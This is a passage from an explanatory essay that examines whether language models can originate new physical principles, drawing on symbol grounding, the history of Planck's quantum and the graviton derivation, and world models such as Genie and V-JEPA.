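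Harnad, a cognitive scientist, described the related symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese goes from one meaningless string to another. At least some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols, and Harnad proposed the ability to perceive and sort the things they stand for. Zahavy applies this to physics, arguing that an LLM is "structurally incapable" of the jump because it handles the word "falling" but has no access to falling itself.

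The Chinese Room does not support that conclusion. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If a native speaker could answer a question with a new theory of gravity, so could the room, though the man inside would not understand what he had written. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts a similar consequence. He thinks LLMs borrow their connection to the world from human raters, and that no test in language can distinguish real grounding from a powerful enough command of language. If he is right, we can't infer from an LLM's lack of grounding which sentences it will fail to produce.

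Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, still defends the need for a body. He requires a robot that learns categories by acting on things and finding out whether it acted correctly, so passive video would not be enough. But he estimates that a learner may need to ground only about 1,000 words this way, mostly ones children learn early, and can learn the rest from definitions. A robot with a toddler's experience could therefore learn "gravitational field" from a textbook, without simulating an elevator. Harnad adds that an ungrounded LLM can teach new words to a grounded reader. By the same reasoning, a physicist could understand a new principle even if the LLM that wrote it did not.

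As *Sense-Making Reconsidered* points out, embodied accounts of cognition long held that linguistic competence like that of today's LLMs was impossible without a living being's perspective. So either LLMs have such a perspective, or the competence does not require one. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, adds that whatever critics require of LLMs must also hold for people. Physicists, for example, reason well about electron spin, which nobody has ever felt.

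Zahavy's other reason is that LLMs learn statistical patterns. This describes the training objective, which determines which outputs score well but not how the network computes them. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that it had built an internal record of the board. When they altered that record, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered position. Networks that score equally well can also work differently. For this reason, *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) argues that some useful abilities of LLMs need a separate explanation.

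The training objective can also make a model seem worse at reasoning than it is. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out that developers train a base model, which has not yet been trained on feedback, to continue text rather than to be correct. If it continues a bad argument with more bad reasoning, it may be doing what its training rewarded, so the error is poor evidence that it cannot reason.

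*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) contains a better argument for Zahavy. Dalla Riva splits a model's best achievable prediction error into a part that nothing can remove and an excess that depends on how the model represents the world. The excess vanishes only if the model distinguishes all the situations that its training text treats differently. Physicists before Einstein wrote about gravity and acceleration in different terms, so training on their work would reward a model for distinguishing the two, while Einstein's achievement was to put them together. This is a difficulty, but it doesn't prove that a model can't do the same, because a model can distinguish two things and still represent what they have in common.

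The answer also depends on what "LLM" now covers. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent could get the grounding it needs in a purely digital environment, by predicting, acting and learning from the results. Many current systems do some of this. They train on images as well as text, learn from feedback on whether their answers work, and use tools. A system that can write code can simulate an accelerating box in a few dozen lines and check what happens when the cable is cut.

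Such a simulation would contain only the physics programmed into it, so it could not reveal that light bends unless someone had already assumed that it does. Einstein's imagination had the same limit. Learned simulators such as Genie, Zahavy's proposed remedy, may do better, but a system that writes its own simulations already does something like the manipulation that he says LLMs lack. He could reply that such a system is no longer just an LLM. That would save his claim but limit it to text-only models, which few laboratories now treat as their best systems.

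### Abduction in appearance only

A month before Zahavy's preprint, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argued in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing* that LLMs do not perform abduction at all. They describe LLMs as having a "stochastic core" with an "abductive appearance". Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, an LLM may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then pick the battery. On their account, the model is reproducing explanations that people have written, along with their habit of ending with the most likely cause, so its answer looks like inference to the best explanation. They add that LLMs tend to offer an explanation even when there is too little evidence for one.

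Their diagnosis is nearly the reverse of Zahavy's. He thinks LLMs can derive and check consequences but cannot originate the hypothesis, while they think LLMs easily generate hypotheses, some of them useful and new to the people reading them, but cannot test them against the world without outside help. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* supports them with the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between explanations that are "lovely" (elegant and satisfying) and those that are likely to be true. It argued in 2026 that training on what people find compelling favours the lovely ones. That would be a serious fault in a medical adviser, but it is partly a virtue in someone looking for a new principle of physics, as long as somebody else does the testing.

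Floridi and colleagues answer five objections to their own thesis. The most important is that LLMs sometimes outperform people on reasoning tasks. They reply that the model has probably seen many similar examples and may fail if the format changes. This can be true of a particular test, but as a general answer it makes the thesis hard to refute, because it treats success as good pattern matching and failure as a lack of reasoning. They similarly argue that if developers added an "abduction engine" to a future system, that would only confirm that LLMs needed one.

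The evidence is also limited, because Floridi and colleagues wrote the sample dialogues themselves as illustrations, and much of the research they cite concerns GPT-3 and GPT-4. They restrict their argument to text-only models that predict the next token, and take no position on later designs.

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning, which Floridi and colleagues regard as more of the same prediction. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) lends them some support, reporting that performance barely dropped when researchers removed half of these written steps. The steps may therefore not produce the answer, but it could still come from an inference that they don't show. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, take a middle position, in which LLMs extrapolate from their training data in directions that the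 prompt sets. On that view, only tests can show how far the extrapolation can go.

The tests so far are not encouraging, though most use everyday or artificial puzzles. Salimi, Adim and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, surveyed the research and concluded that abductive reasoning in LLMs is still at an early stage. According to Balani and Panda, the survey covered models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so we may not learn much from it about the strongest systems. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, have since introduced a test of whether LLMs can infer the hidden hypothesis behind observed behaviour.

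In a companion paper, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that LLMs do not solve the symbol grounding problem but get around it by using content that people have already grounded. Harnad replied that "cheating" is a better word. The paper also gives a formal definition of hallucination. For a given question, let P_human be the set of propositions that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable written sources, and P_AI the set that the model's output expresses. The model is sound when

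P_AI ⊆ P_human

and anything outside P_human is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. If the equivalence principle went beyond what anyone could draw from the literature of 1907, as Zahavy believes, an LLM that proposed it then would have been hallucinating by this definition. The definition suits a system that answers questions from existing knowledge, but it cannot separate a discovery from a mistake.

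Balani and Panda conclude from this work that adding senses to an LLM would not by itself explain how it forms concepts of its own. They also doubt that Einstein is the right model for scientific discovery, since Max Planck introduced the quantum without imagining any bodily experience.

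## Planck's quantum and the graviton: cases offered against the need for a body

Three replies to Zahavy from August 2026 each describe a way to reach a scientific idea without imagining a bodily experience. Balani and Panda cite Max Planck's discovery of the quantum. Yong Zheng-Xin, in a blog post, cites a derivation of general relativity from particle physics. Farmer cites an episode in which an AI matched diagrams from different fields.

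### What Planck was answering in 1900

Planck was studying the light inside a hot oven. Once the light and the walls are at the same temperature, the spectrum depends on that temperature alone, and physicists call it blackbody radiation. Classical physics gives every mode of vibration the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The number of modes keeps growing with frequency, so the total energy comes out infinite, a result known as the ultraviolet catastrophe. On Balani and Panda's account, Planck could not accept an infinite prediction for a finite quantity. He escaped it by postulating that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of

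E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h is a new constant. They add that the data of 1900 did not expose the failure, so a program that compresses data could not have found it.

The dates don't fit this story, though many textbooks tell it. In June 1900 Lord Rayleigh proposed the classical law only for long wavelengths. The infinite total became an issue in 1905, in papers by Rayleigh, James Jeans and Einstein, and Paul Ehrenfest named the catastrophe in 1911. Data were also available. For an oven at 1,500 kelvin, the classical law overstates the radiation at a wavelength of 2 micrometres by a factor of 25, and experimenters in Berlin had already measured that part of the spectrum.

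Planck was trying to save a different formula, Wien's law. It fitted the short wavelengths well, and he believed he had derived it from thermodynamics. On 7 October 1900 the experimenter Heinrich Rubens told him that it failed at long wavelengths. At 51 micrometres and 1,500 kelvin, Wien's law gives only about a sixth of the true radiation.

Planck found a better formula within hours. He worked with the entropy S of an oscillator in the oven wall, as a function of its average energy U. Wien's law makes the second derivative of S proportional to −1/U, while Rubens's results required −1/U². Planck chose a simple expression that approaches the first when U is small and the second when U is large. In modern symbols it is

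d²S/dU² = −k / (U(U + hν))

Since dS/dU is 1/T, integrating once gives

U = hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Wien's law is Planck's law without the −1. In terms of description length, adding those two symbols removed an error of a factor of six, which is the sort of improvement Schmidhuber's compressor would search for. Balani and Panda grant that Planck's formula already fitted the data, and argue that only the idea behind it, E = hν, could not have been reached by induction.

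### Where the quantum came from

Planck presented that idea on 14 December. He divided the energy of N oscillators into P equal elements and counted the ways of sharing them out, which number

W = (N + P − 1)! / (P! (N − 1)!)

For example, two energy elements can be distributed among three oscillators in six ways. Putting the number of ways, W, into Boltzmann's entropy formula, S = k ln W, gives Planck's October formula if each element has energy hν. An earlier theorem by Wien requires this energy to be proportional to the frequency ν, and the measured spectrum fixes the value of h.

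Boltzmann had used energy elements in 1877 as an aid to counting, and had let their size shrink to zero at the end of the calculation. If Planck had done the same, he would have got the classical law. His new step was therefore to keep their size finite, because only then did the result agree with the data. The value of k he obtained from radiation also immediately gave him a value for the charge of the electron about 2 per cent from the modern one, so the evidence in 1900 offered more support for the deeper idea than Balani and Panda suggest.

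They quote Planck's description of this step as "an act of desperation", from a letter he wrote in 1931. He explained there that he already knew the right formula and had to find a theoretical interpretation, whatever it took. So he mainly found it intolerable that a successful formula had no explanation. The letter also gives them some support, since Planck recalled that classical physics would have let all energy drain from matter into radiation. But he was writing 31 years later, and his papers of 1900 don't raise that problem.

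Historians also disagree about whether Planck proposed a new principle in 1900. Kuhn argued in a 1978 book that Planck did not yet mean that an oscillator's energy could take only certain values, and that Einstein and others were the first to see that the theory required this. Balani and Panda likewise say that Planck at first treated the quantum as a formal device.

The example still works as an argument against the need for a body, because Planck worked from a curve, thermodynamics and a counting formula from the literature, and no bodily sensation corresponds to an energy element. If anything, the real history brings the discovery closer to what an LLM might do. The example is less useful against the other half of Zahavy's argument, because Planck had an error signal, while Einstein had very little of one when he worked on gravity.

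### A physical cost of being wrong

Balani and Panda don't conclude that LLMs can jump. They replace the missing body with another missing ingredient, a physical penalty for error. They call a system thermodynamically coupled if

∂E_cost/∂ε > 0, where ε = |ŷ − y*|

Here ŷ is the system's answer, y* is the correct one, and E_cost is the energy the system spends on the operation. A coupled system uses more energy the further its answer is from the correct one, which creates pressure to revise. They propose that only a system with this link between error and energy can generate a genuinely new axiom. An LLM with fixed weights lacks this link because it uses as much electricity to compute a false word as a true one.

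The definition is hard to apply even to Planck. No physical system has access to y*, so the cost can depend only on something observable, such as a clash with data or a failed check. Software can already meet that weaker condition. A theorem prover that searches until a checker accepts its proof uses more energy the longer it fails. If this counts as coupling, some AI systems have it, and if it doesn't, we need a reason to think Planck's brain had it. Balani and Panda acknowledge that the historical record contains no direct measurement of his costs. They offer Boltzmann as a second example, since he suffered professionally for defending atoms. But atoms exist, so he suffered for being right, which is the reverse of what the definition requires.

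Their formal support is a softmax theorem, which they take from Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*. An LLM gives each possible next token i a score xᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/τ)

The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how evenly the probability is spread. The entropy of the prediction is

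H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H of the model's next-token distribution is near zero when the model is almost sure of the next token, and about 2.3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) when ten tokens are equally likely. The theorem's first claim is that, with the weights and τ fixed, H depends only on the context (the text so far), which is true by definition. Its second claim is that H is therefore independent of whether the context is familiar or calls for reasoning beyond the training data. This does not follow, because familiarity varies with the context, so H can vary with it. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer depends only on the mercury's volume, but it still tracks the temperature of the room.

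Even a valid version would show nothing about abduction, because the theorem concerns confidence in the next token, not hypotheses. If a person's brain follows physical laws, that person's confidence also depends only on the state of the brain and what reaches it, so the same argument would wrongly imply that people can't form hypotheses.

### The entropy figures

The figures Balani and Panda cite, in which accuracy falls from 100% to 17% while entropy barely changes, also come from Gamal Eldin. The main experiment had 18 physics tasks, six each at easy, medium and hard levels. The easy tasks required textbook results, such as the period of a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth. The medium ones changed a law, for instance by making gravity weaken with distance to the power 2.5, and the hard ones used stranger combinations. A larger run on GPT-4o-mini used 3,000 mathematics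 problems.

| Model | Correct: easy, medium, hard | Mean entropy in nats: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 4/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.339, 0.361, 0.357 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4/6, 0/6, 1/6 | 0.360, 0.354, 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 6/6, 4/6, 1/6 | 0.091, 0.103, 0.102 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0%, 81.9%, 61.8% | 0.172, 0.167, 0.186 |

All four models date from 2024 and are far behind current systems. The drop from six correct answers to one is probably real, but there is much weaker evidence that entropy stayed flat. Gamal Eldin decided in advance to call entropy flat if the averages differed by less than 0.10 nats. That is more than the 70B model's entropy on the easy tasks, so its entropy could have doubled and still counted as flat. It actually rose by about 12%. The paper gives p-values of at least 0.568 for this model's comparisons, but a standard test on its published averages and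 spreads gives about 0.1 for easy against hard tasks, if the spreads are across the six tasks.

Averages also don't test the claim that entropy cannot separate knowledge from confabulation. Testing it would require comparing the entropy of right and wrong answers to questions of similar difficulty. Averaging over every token in a long answer can also hide uncertainty about the few tokens that matter. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Nature* that entropy helps flag wrong answers when it is computed over the meanings of several sampled replies.

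The most serious problem is that the tasks ask for consequences of stated laws, which is deduction. Zahavy, Balani and Panda all think LLMs do deduction well, and a model's failure at it doesn't show whether the model can propose a law. Balani and Panda describe a better experiment, which they did not run. They would build hardware in which correcting a larger error takes more energy, then see whether its hypotheses hold up better than an LLM's as problems get more complex. They say that if the hardware's confidence became more accurate but nothing else improved, that would count against the stronger form of their proposal.

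### General relativity from a massless particle

Balani and Panda report Zheng-Xin's objection that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one. Richard Feynman later reached the same equations by treating gravity as a force carried by a particle, the graviton, in the flat spacetime of special relativity. In his Caltech lectures of 1962–63, he imagined how scientists on Venus might reason if they knew every other field in physics and had just discovered that large neutral masses attract each other.

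1. Gravity has a very long range, so its carrier has no mass. A carrier with mass would produce a force that dies away exponentially.
2. Every particle has a fixed spin. Carriers of odd spin make like charges repel, as photons (spin 1) do between electrons, so the graviton's spin is even. A spin-0 carrier would couple to the trace of the stress-energy tensor, which is zero for light, so starlight would not bend. Nordström's theory has this defect. Spin 2 is the next possibility.
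3. Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli found the equation for a free massless spin-2 field in 1939. With matter as its source, it is consistent only if the energy and momentum of the source are conserved.
4. Matter exchanges energy with the gravitational field, so the energy of matter alone is not conserved. The field's own energy has to be part of the source. Including it changes the equation, which changes the field's energy, which requires another correction, and so on without end.
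5. The corrections add up to Einstein's field equations. In 1970 Stanley Deser showed that, with a suitable choice of variables, a single correction is enough. Rulers and clocks then respond only to the combination of the flat metric and the graviton field, so nobody can detect the flat spacetime that the argument started from.

Steven Weinberg's contribution bears most directly on Zahavy's argument. In 1964 he considered a collision that also emits a graviton of very low energy. Let pₙ be the energy and momentum of particle n, counted as positive for particles coming out and negative for those going in, and let fₙ be the strength with which gravitons couple to it. Observers in relative motion agree on the probability of the event only if

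Σ fₙ pₙ = 0

Conservation of energy and momentum already requires Σ pₙ = 0. For collisions at arbitrary angles, both sums can be zero only if all the fₙ are equal. Gravity therefore couples to every particle in the same way, which makes gravitational mass equal to inertial mass. For spins above 2, the corresponding condition requires the couplings to be zero, so such particles cannot carry a long-range force.

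Einstein had to assume that gravitational and inertial mass are equal, and Weinberg later deduced it. Zahavy is right that nobody can deduce a theory's axioms within that theory, but an axiom of one theory may be a theorem of another. Someone who starts from quantum mechanics and special relativity can learn that everything falls the same way without imagining a falling observer.

The derivation also assumes, among other things, that the field equations contain no more than two derivatives. Thanu Padmanabhan argued in 2008 that the assumptions do not single out Einstein's theory, partly because physicists can define the field's energy in more than one way. Deser defended the derivation in 2010. Even if Deser is right, someone has to choose a definition of the energy, and physicists who already know the answer find it easier to choose well.

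### How much hindsight matters

Nobody could have followed this route in 1907, because physicists had no concept of spin until the 1920s and the spin-2 equation is from 1939. The graviton argument therefore doesn't show that an AI with only Einstein's knowledge could have found general relativity. It also depends on quantum mechanics, whose principles other people had to invent, so it moves the jump earlier in history.

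Hindsight does much less to weaken the narrower claim that a body isn't needed. If a valid argument leads to general relativity from premises that don't involve imagined falling, then the theory can be reached without imagining a fall, no matter when someone discovers the argument. The practical worry is that Feynman knew which equations he was aiming for, which makes it easier to select premises and to recognise when the corrections are complete.

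Part of Feynman's route was available as early as 1912, though. The weak-field equation that Einstein wrote in his Zurich notebook that year and then rejected is the spin-2 equation in a particular choice of coordinates. He also knew that the field's energy must be part of the source. A physicist who kept that equation and repaired its conservation law order by order would have been following Feynman's route without any quantum theory. Zahavy classes the proposal of a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's as deduction, so he would have difficulty classing this repair as anything else. But he could still ask where the physicist got the requirement that all energy gravitates, which Einstein had reached through the equivalence principle.

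### Farmer's matching diagrams

Farmer argues that a suitable diagram or notation can take the place of a body. He requires the new representation to make an inference possible, or much less computationally demanding, while keeping the structure that the inference depends on. He calls this representational grounding and applies it to identity abduction, the checkable proposal that two separately developed structures are the same object.

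When Claude Fable 5 matched Farmer's diagram of gravitational memory, the permanent distortion that gravitational waves leave behind, with maps of weak lensing, the two theories shared the factor (ℓ − 1)ℓ(ℓ + 1)(ℓ + 2). In both, a pattern of short headless lines on a sphere is derived from a scalar, a single number at each point, by taking second derivatives and removing the trace. Applying this operation and then its adjoint, which turns the lines back into a scalar, gives ½Δ(Δ + 2), where Δ is the Laplacian on the sphere. For a pattern of angular scale ℓ, Δ equals −ℓ(ℓ + 1), which produces the shared factor. The algebra is right, but it holds for every field on a sphere derived from a scalar in this way, so the agreement follows once someone notices that both fields are of that type. Farmer also reports a numerical test that recovered an artificial source with a relative error of 1.2 ×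 10⁻¹⁶, which is the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Multiplying by almost any known factor and then dividing by it would give a similar error.

Farmer argues that the drawing style had to provide the link because the fields share no vocabulary precise enough for a text search to connect them. Yet his own verification uses spin-weighted spherical harmonics, which Ezra Newman and Roger Penrose introduced in 1966 to study gravitational radiation and which cosmologists adopted in the 1990s for maps of the cosmic microwave background. A search for that phrase might have found the connection without a picture. The figure given to the model also contained labels and equations, and the model had already worked on the same research programme, so Farmer cannot tell whether the drawing style, the text in the figure or the earlier work led it to the connection.

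Even if critics accept the episode as an abduction, it can't show how often such a system succeeds, and it doesn't explain how the model made the abduction. Farmer accepts these limits and proposes a benchmark, DAB-30, to go beyond them.

DAB-30 consists of thirty scientific figures, which a system receives without explanation. Some have a documented counterpart in another field, some are decoys that look right but break an essential symmetry, and the rest are open cases. The system must either find a counterpart, state the mapping and try to refute it, or abstain. A false discovery is penalized more than a missed one. Other runs replace the figure with its equations alone or with prose alone, or use an ordinary text search as a baseline. Farmer says his theory loses what is distinctive about it if the baseline finds counterparts as reliably as matching by drawing conventions. The August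 paper reports no results and leaves the runs to a sequel.

If disembodied systems pass the test, embodiment is not necessary for identity abduction. But their failure would not show that it is necessary, because poor visual perception or weak mathematics could just as easily be the cause, and the test includes no embodied system for comparison.

### One route among several

Einstein himself provides a better example of Farmer's idea than the lensing maps do. In March 1905 he calculated the probability that radiation of energy E and high frequency ν, filling a volume V₀, would by chance all be found in a smaller part V of it. The result was

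(V/V₀)^(E/hν)

For a gas of n independent particles, the probability is (V/V₀)ⁿ. Einstein matched the exponents and proposed that such light behaves as if it consisted of E/hν independent quanta. This explicit mapping predicted how the energy of electrons knocked out of a metal depends on the light's frequency, and Robert Millikan confirmed the prediction about a decade later. Einstein reached one of the founding ideas of quantum physics by comparing two formulas, two years before he imagined the falling man.

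Together, the Planck and graviton cases are enough to reject the claim that new principles in physics always require a felt simulation. Einstein may still have found the equivalence principle through simulation, and it may still be a good method. Zahavy writes that Einstein used the sensation of gravity to prune the search space of possible axioms. Other guides can also shorten a search, as thermodynamics and Rubens's data did for Planck and the requirements of special relativity did for Weinberg.

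The successes of Planck, Einstein, Feynman and Weinberg cannot show that training on text is enough, because all four had bodies and decades of experience of the physical world. A defender of embodiment can say that their formulas had meaning for them only because of that experience. Claude Fable 5, the only machine in the three replies, proposed no new law.

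## Genie and other world models: the proposed way forward

A system without a body could still get something like physical experience from a simulator. Zahavy proposes this as the way past the limits of LLMs, but he doesn't think generating video is enough. He contrasts Google's Veo, which generates video clips, with its Genie, which generates scenes that a user or a program can act in.

Veo generates a video clip from a prompt. Zahavy grants that its clips often look physically right, but he attributes this to correlation. In his view, an apple falls because unsupported objects nearly always fall in the training videos, not because the network models gravity. Genie generates a scene frame by frame and accepts an action before each frame, so an agent can see the results of its actions. Zahavy writes that an AI must be able to take control of the elevator and cut the cable to repeat Einstein's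 thought experiment.

He takes this distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who separates seeing that two things go together from making one of them happen. A falling barometer usually precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. Someone who only watches barometers cannot learn this directly.

### How the first Genie worked

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the first version of Genie, a system with three parts, on 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a landscape. The videos did not record which buttons the players had pressed, so the system had to learn what counts as an action from the video alone.

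1. The video tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of codes from a list of 1,024, much as an LLM's tokenizer turns a sentence into word fragments.
2. The latent action model looks at the frames so far and the frame that comes next, and summarises the change between them as one of eight codes. A second network then has to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and that one code. The code carries so little information that training pushes it to record the most important change, such as "the character moved right".
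3. The dynamics model, with 10.1 billion of the system's 10.7 billion parameters, receives the earlier frames and an action code and predicts the next frame's codes.

To play, a person supplies a picture and picks one of the eight actions. The dynamics model predicts the next frame, the tokenizer turns it back into an image, and the person picks again. At first nobody knows what each action does, but Bruce and colleagues found that each action kept the same meaning across scenes.

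They also measured how much the actions mattered. They generated a video twice, once with the actions inferred from a real clip and once with random ones, and compared both with the real clip:

Δ PSNR = PSNR(real, inferred actions) − PSNR(real, random actions)

PSNR is a standard measure, in decibels, of how closely two images match. After four frames, random actions lowered it by 1.91 decibels in a mid-sized version trained on the games, which means roughly 55% more squared error. This shows that the actions have effects, but not that the effects are physically correct. Platform games would be a poor source of correct physics, since their characters can often change direction in mid-air.

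Zahavy overstates the contrast between Genie and Veo. Genie's dynamics model also learns by predicting what usually comes next in videos, so if Veo's falling apple is based only on correlation, so is Genie's. The difference is that a user of Genie can steer every frame, while a user of a video generator typically describes the whole clip in advance.

The eight actions also aren't quite interventions in Pearl's sense, because the latent action model infers each one from its visible result. When a player holds the "right" button against a wall, nothing moves, and the frames look the same as if the player had pressed nothing. The codes therefore label visible changes rather than attempts, and choosing a code requests a type of change. An agent that cuts the cable doesn't know the result in advance, and none of the eight codes stands for that attempt.

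### From sixteen frames to two minutes

The first Genie could use only 16 frames of context, or 1.6 seconds of video, and generated about one frame per second. Google DeepMind (2024) followed it with Genie 2, which produced three-dimensional scenes that a person or an AI agent could explore with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 2 could also simulate different actions from the same starting frame, which is closer to what Zahavy's proposal requires.

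Genie 3, from August 2025, ran in real time at 24 frames per second. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, it took up to a minute of earlier detail into account, and its scenes stayed consistent for several minutes. Starling Lab (2026) reported that sessions in the public version stopped after 60 seconds.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version on 27 October 2026. This version adds sound and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes. Users can change the scene by typing an instruction while it runs, so "the cable snaps" is now a possible action. Google says the model can simulate collisions and aerodynamics, though *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company calls it early and experimental.

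| Version | How an agent acts | How long a scene stays consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Genie, February 2024 | eight learned actions | memory of 1.6 seconds |
| Genie 2, December 2024 | keyboard and mouse | up to a minute |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | keyboard and text | several minutes as announced, 60-second sessions in public |
| Genie 4, October 2026 | keyboard and text | up to two minutes |

Genie generates these scenes without a game engine, as a researcher explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert*. A game engine stores the position of every object, so a locked door stays locked while the player is elsewhere. Genie has to generate the door again when the player returns. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' observations of Google's own demonstration footage, in which a castle tower changes from square to round and a motorcyclist who set out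 bareheaded is later wearing a helmet. These observations are casual, but anyone can check them against the video.

Genie 4 also relies on a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which breaks a complicated request into steps, checks the frames as they appear and makes corrections. 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) gives the example of a kitchen fire, where smoke should come first, then the sprinklers, then people reacting. A pure video model tends to lose this causal order. Zahavy wanted world models to give language models a sense of how physical events unfold, but Genie 4 depends on a language model for part of that sense.

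### LeCun's and Li's alternatives

Zahavy cites two critics of LLMs, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who have both built other kinds of world models. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs, thinks that predicting every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the flutter of each leaf. His design, JEPA, instead predicts an abstract summary of the next scene. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To plan a movement, the model predicts the summary that would follow from each of various actions and picks the action whose summary is closest to that of a goal picture. It moved objects this way in laboratories that weren't in its training data.

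Li's company, World Labs, released Marble in November 2025. Marble turns text or pictures into a three-dimensional scene that the user can save as a file. A tower in that file stays square however often the user looks away. But the file describes shapes and surfaces, and the user has to load it into a physics engine to make anything in it fall.

V-JEPA 2 could give nearly the same summary to two situations that differ in irrelevant details. This is an advantage for Einstein's elevator, because the equivalence principle is a claim that two situations are the same. But a summary is a long list of numbers, and nobody designed it to state such claims.

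### How researchers measure physical accuracy

Popular AI points out that Google launched Genie 4 without a physics benchmark that others could repeat. Benchmarks exist for video generators, and the best known is Physics-IQ, which Saman Motamed and colleagues published in January 2025. They filmed 66 short events, such as a row of dominoes toppling, twice each from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds and must generate the next five. The score is based on how closely the generated clip matches the real footage in where, when and how much things move, and 100 means it matches as closely as two real takes of the same event match each other. The best of the models first tested scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its clips were the hardest to tell from real ones. By April 2025 the Chinese company Sand AI reported 56 for its model MAGI-1, and generators have improved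 a good deal since.

A world model's output can therefore look realistic without being physically accurate. But Zahavy could not learn much from the score about how accurately a model would simulate an elevator, because it combines many kinds of event into one number and can't be converted into an error in, say, the acceleration of a falling ball.

Bingyi Kang and colleagues ran a sharper test in 2024. They trained video generators on simple animations of moving and colliding shapes, so they knew the exact law behind every frame. The predictions were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the training range. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times as large or more, and using bigger models did not fix this. When the researchers swapped the colours of shapes that had always appeared in the same colour in training, the generator kept an object's colour and changed its shape within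 a few frames. It seemed to be copying the most similar example it had seen. Those networks were small by today's standards, but the result matters here because a thought experiment is by design a situation outside the usual range.

Another method measures surprise, meaning how far a video departs from what the model predicted. The tester shows a model two nearly identical videos, one of which is impossible (a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out), and checks whether its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported in 2025 that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, got 98% of such pairs right on a test called IntPhys, while models that predict pixels scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. On a harder version released that June, most models did little better than guessing.

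Peirce's schema for abduction also starts from surprise, but a world model registers surprise only when something breaks a familiar pattern. Lead and wood falling at the same rate is a familiar pattern, so a good world model would register no surprise that could prompt an explanation.

### The elevator in a simulator

Suppose that an agent has access to something like Genie 4 and wants to repeat the thought experiment.

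The agent begins with a sealed elevator at rest on Earth, 2.4 metres high, and releases a lead ball and a wooden ball from 1.5 metres above the floor. They land after 0.55 seconds, or 13 frames. If the elevator fills a picture 720 pixels high, each pixel covers 3.3 millimetres, so the agent can confirm that the balls fall at the same rate to within about one part in 450. That is less than half the precision of Newton's pendulums. Next the agent cuts the cable and releases the balls again. If the simulation is accurate, they float where they were released. An elevator falling for two minutes would need a shaft 70 kilometres deep, so two minutes of consistency are ample for these experiments.

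The agent then puts the same cabin in deep space, on top of a rocket that accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The balls should drop exactly as they did on Earth, but a learned simulator could easily make them float instead, because in most footage from inside spacecraft the engines are off and everything floats. Gemini might correct the scene, but its training data included many textbook explanations of the equivalence principle, so its correction would put into the simulation the principle that the agent is meant to discover.

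The agent receives pictures and sound. Zahavy's account depends on the feeling of weight, and Genie has no channel for it. Force sensors in a robot's feet could supply that signal, or an engine could report the force on the floor. But Zahavy doesn't explain why a number from a force sensor would ground a symbol when a number in a text would not.

Even if all of this works and the agent has two recordings that match frame for frame, it still has to take the two steps that Einstein took beyond what the recordings show. It has to extend the match to light and everything else, and it has to treat the field in the accelerating cabin as real gravity.

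### Nobody has described how to get from simulation to axiom

The agent would also have to write the principle down. A world model outputs the next frame, and what it has learned about motion is spread over billions of weights. An axiom has to be a statement from which someone can deduce others, as Einstein deduced that clocks on the floor run slow. So some other component has to turn the simulation into a statement.

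One could try to fit a formula to the heights of the balls with symbolic regression, which failed to recover Newton's law from the network trained on orbits. If this succeeded, it would return z = z₀ − ½gt² for both the elevator on Earth and the rocket. That match would be a useful hint, but the equivalence principle is the claim that every law of physics takes the same form in the two cabins, and a search over formulas for z does not include that claim.

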